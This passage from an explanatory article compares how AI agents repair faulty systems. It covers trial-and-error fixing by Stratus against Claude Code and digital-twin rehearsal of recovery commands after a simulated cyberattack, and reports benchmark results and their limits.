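The fix itself can also serve as the test. If a wrong fix takes two minutes and can be undone cleanly, *L* is smaller than *t* and trying the fix is quicker than a five-minute check. Stratus, one of the agents that Clark and colleagues tested, undoes a failed repair and tries another. It repaired 78.5% of the problems, against 75.6% for Claude Code with the same model, although it diagnosed fewer of them correctly (61.5% against 72.6%). When Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances, Stratus's repair rate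 fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was almost unchanged at 76.3%. The disturbances may have made it harder for Stratus to tell whether a repair had worked.

If a wrong fix would be harmful, an agent can test its proposed fix on a copy of the system first. Gao and colleagues built a replica, or digital twin, of a five-server network. After a simulated cyberattack, a small language model proposes several recovery commands, runs them in the replica and chooses the one with the shortest expected recovery time. This system recovered the network in about 90% of runs, compared with under 75% for much larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its recovery steps also took 15.1% less time, but that figure excludes the time spent planning and testing in the replica, which is the *t* in the engineer's rule. The comparison also took place in the replica, so the trial runs matched the final test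 more closely than they would match a company's real network.

Rehearsing a fix doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their planning becomes less effective if the agent has inferred the wrong attack. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a system that tests the diagnosis as well as the fix, by carrying out the suspected attack in the replica and comparing the effects with those in the real network. A mismatch counts against the diagnosis, but a match is conclusive only if no other likely attack would leave the same traces.
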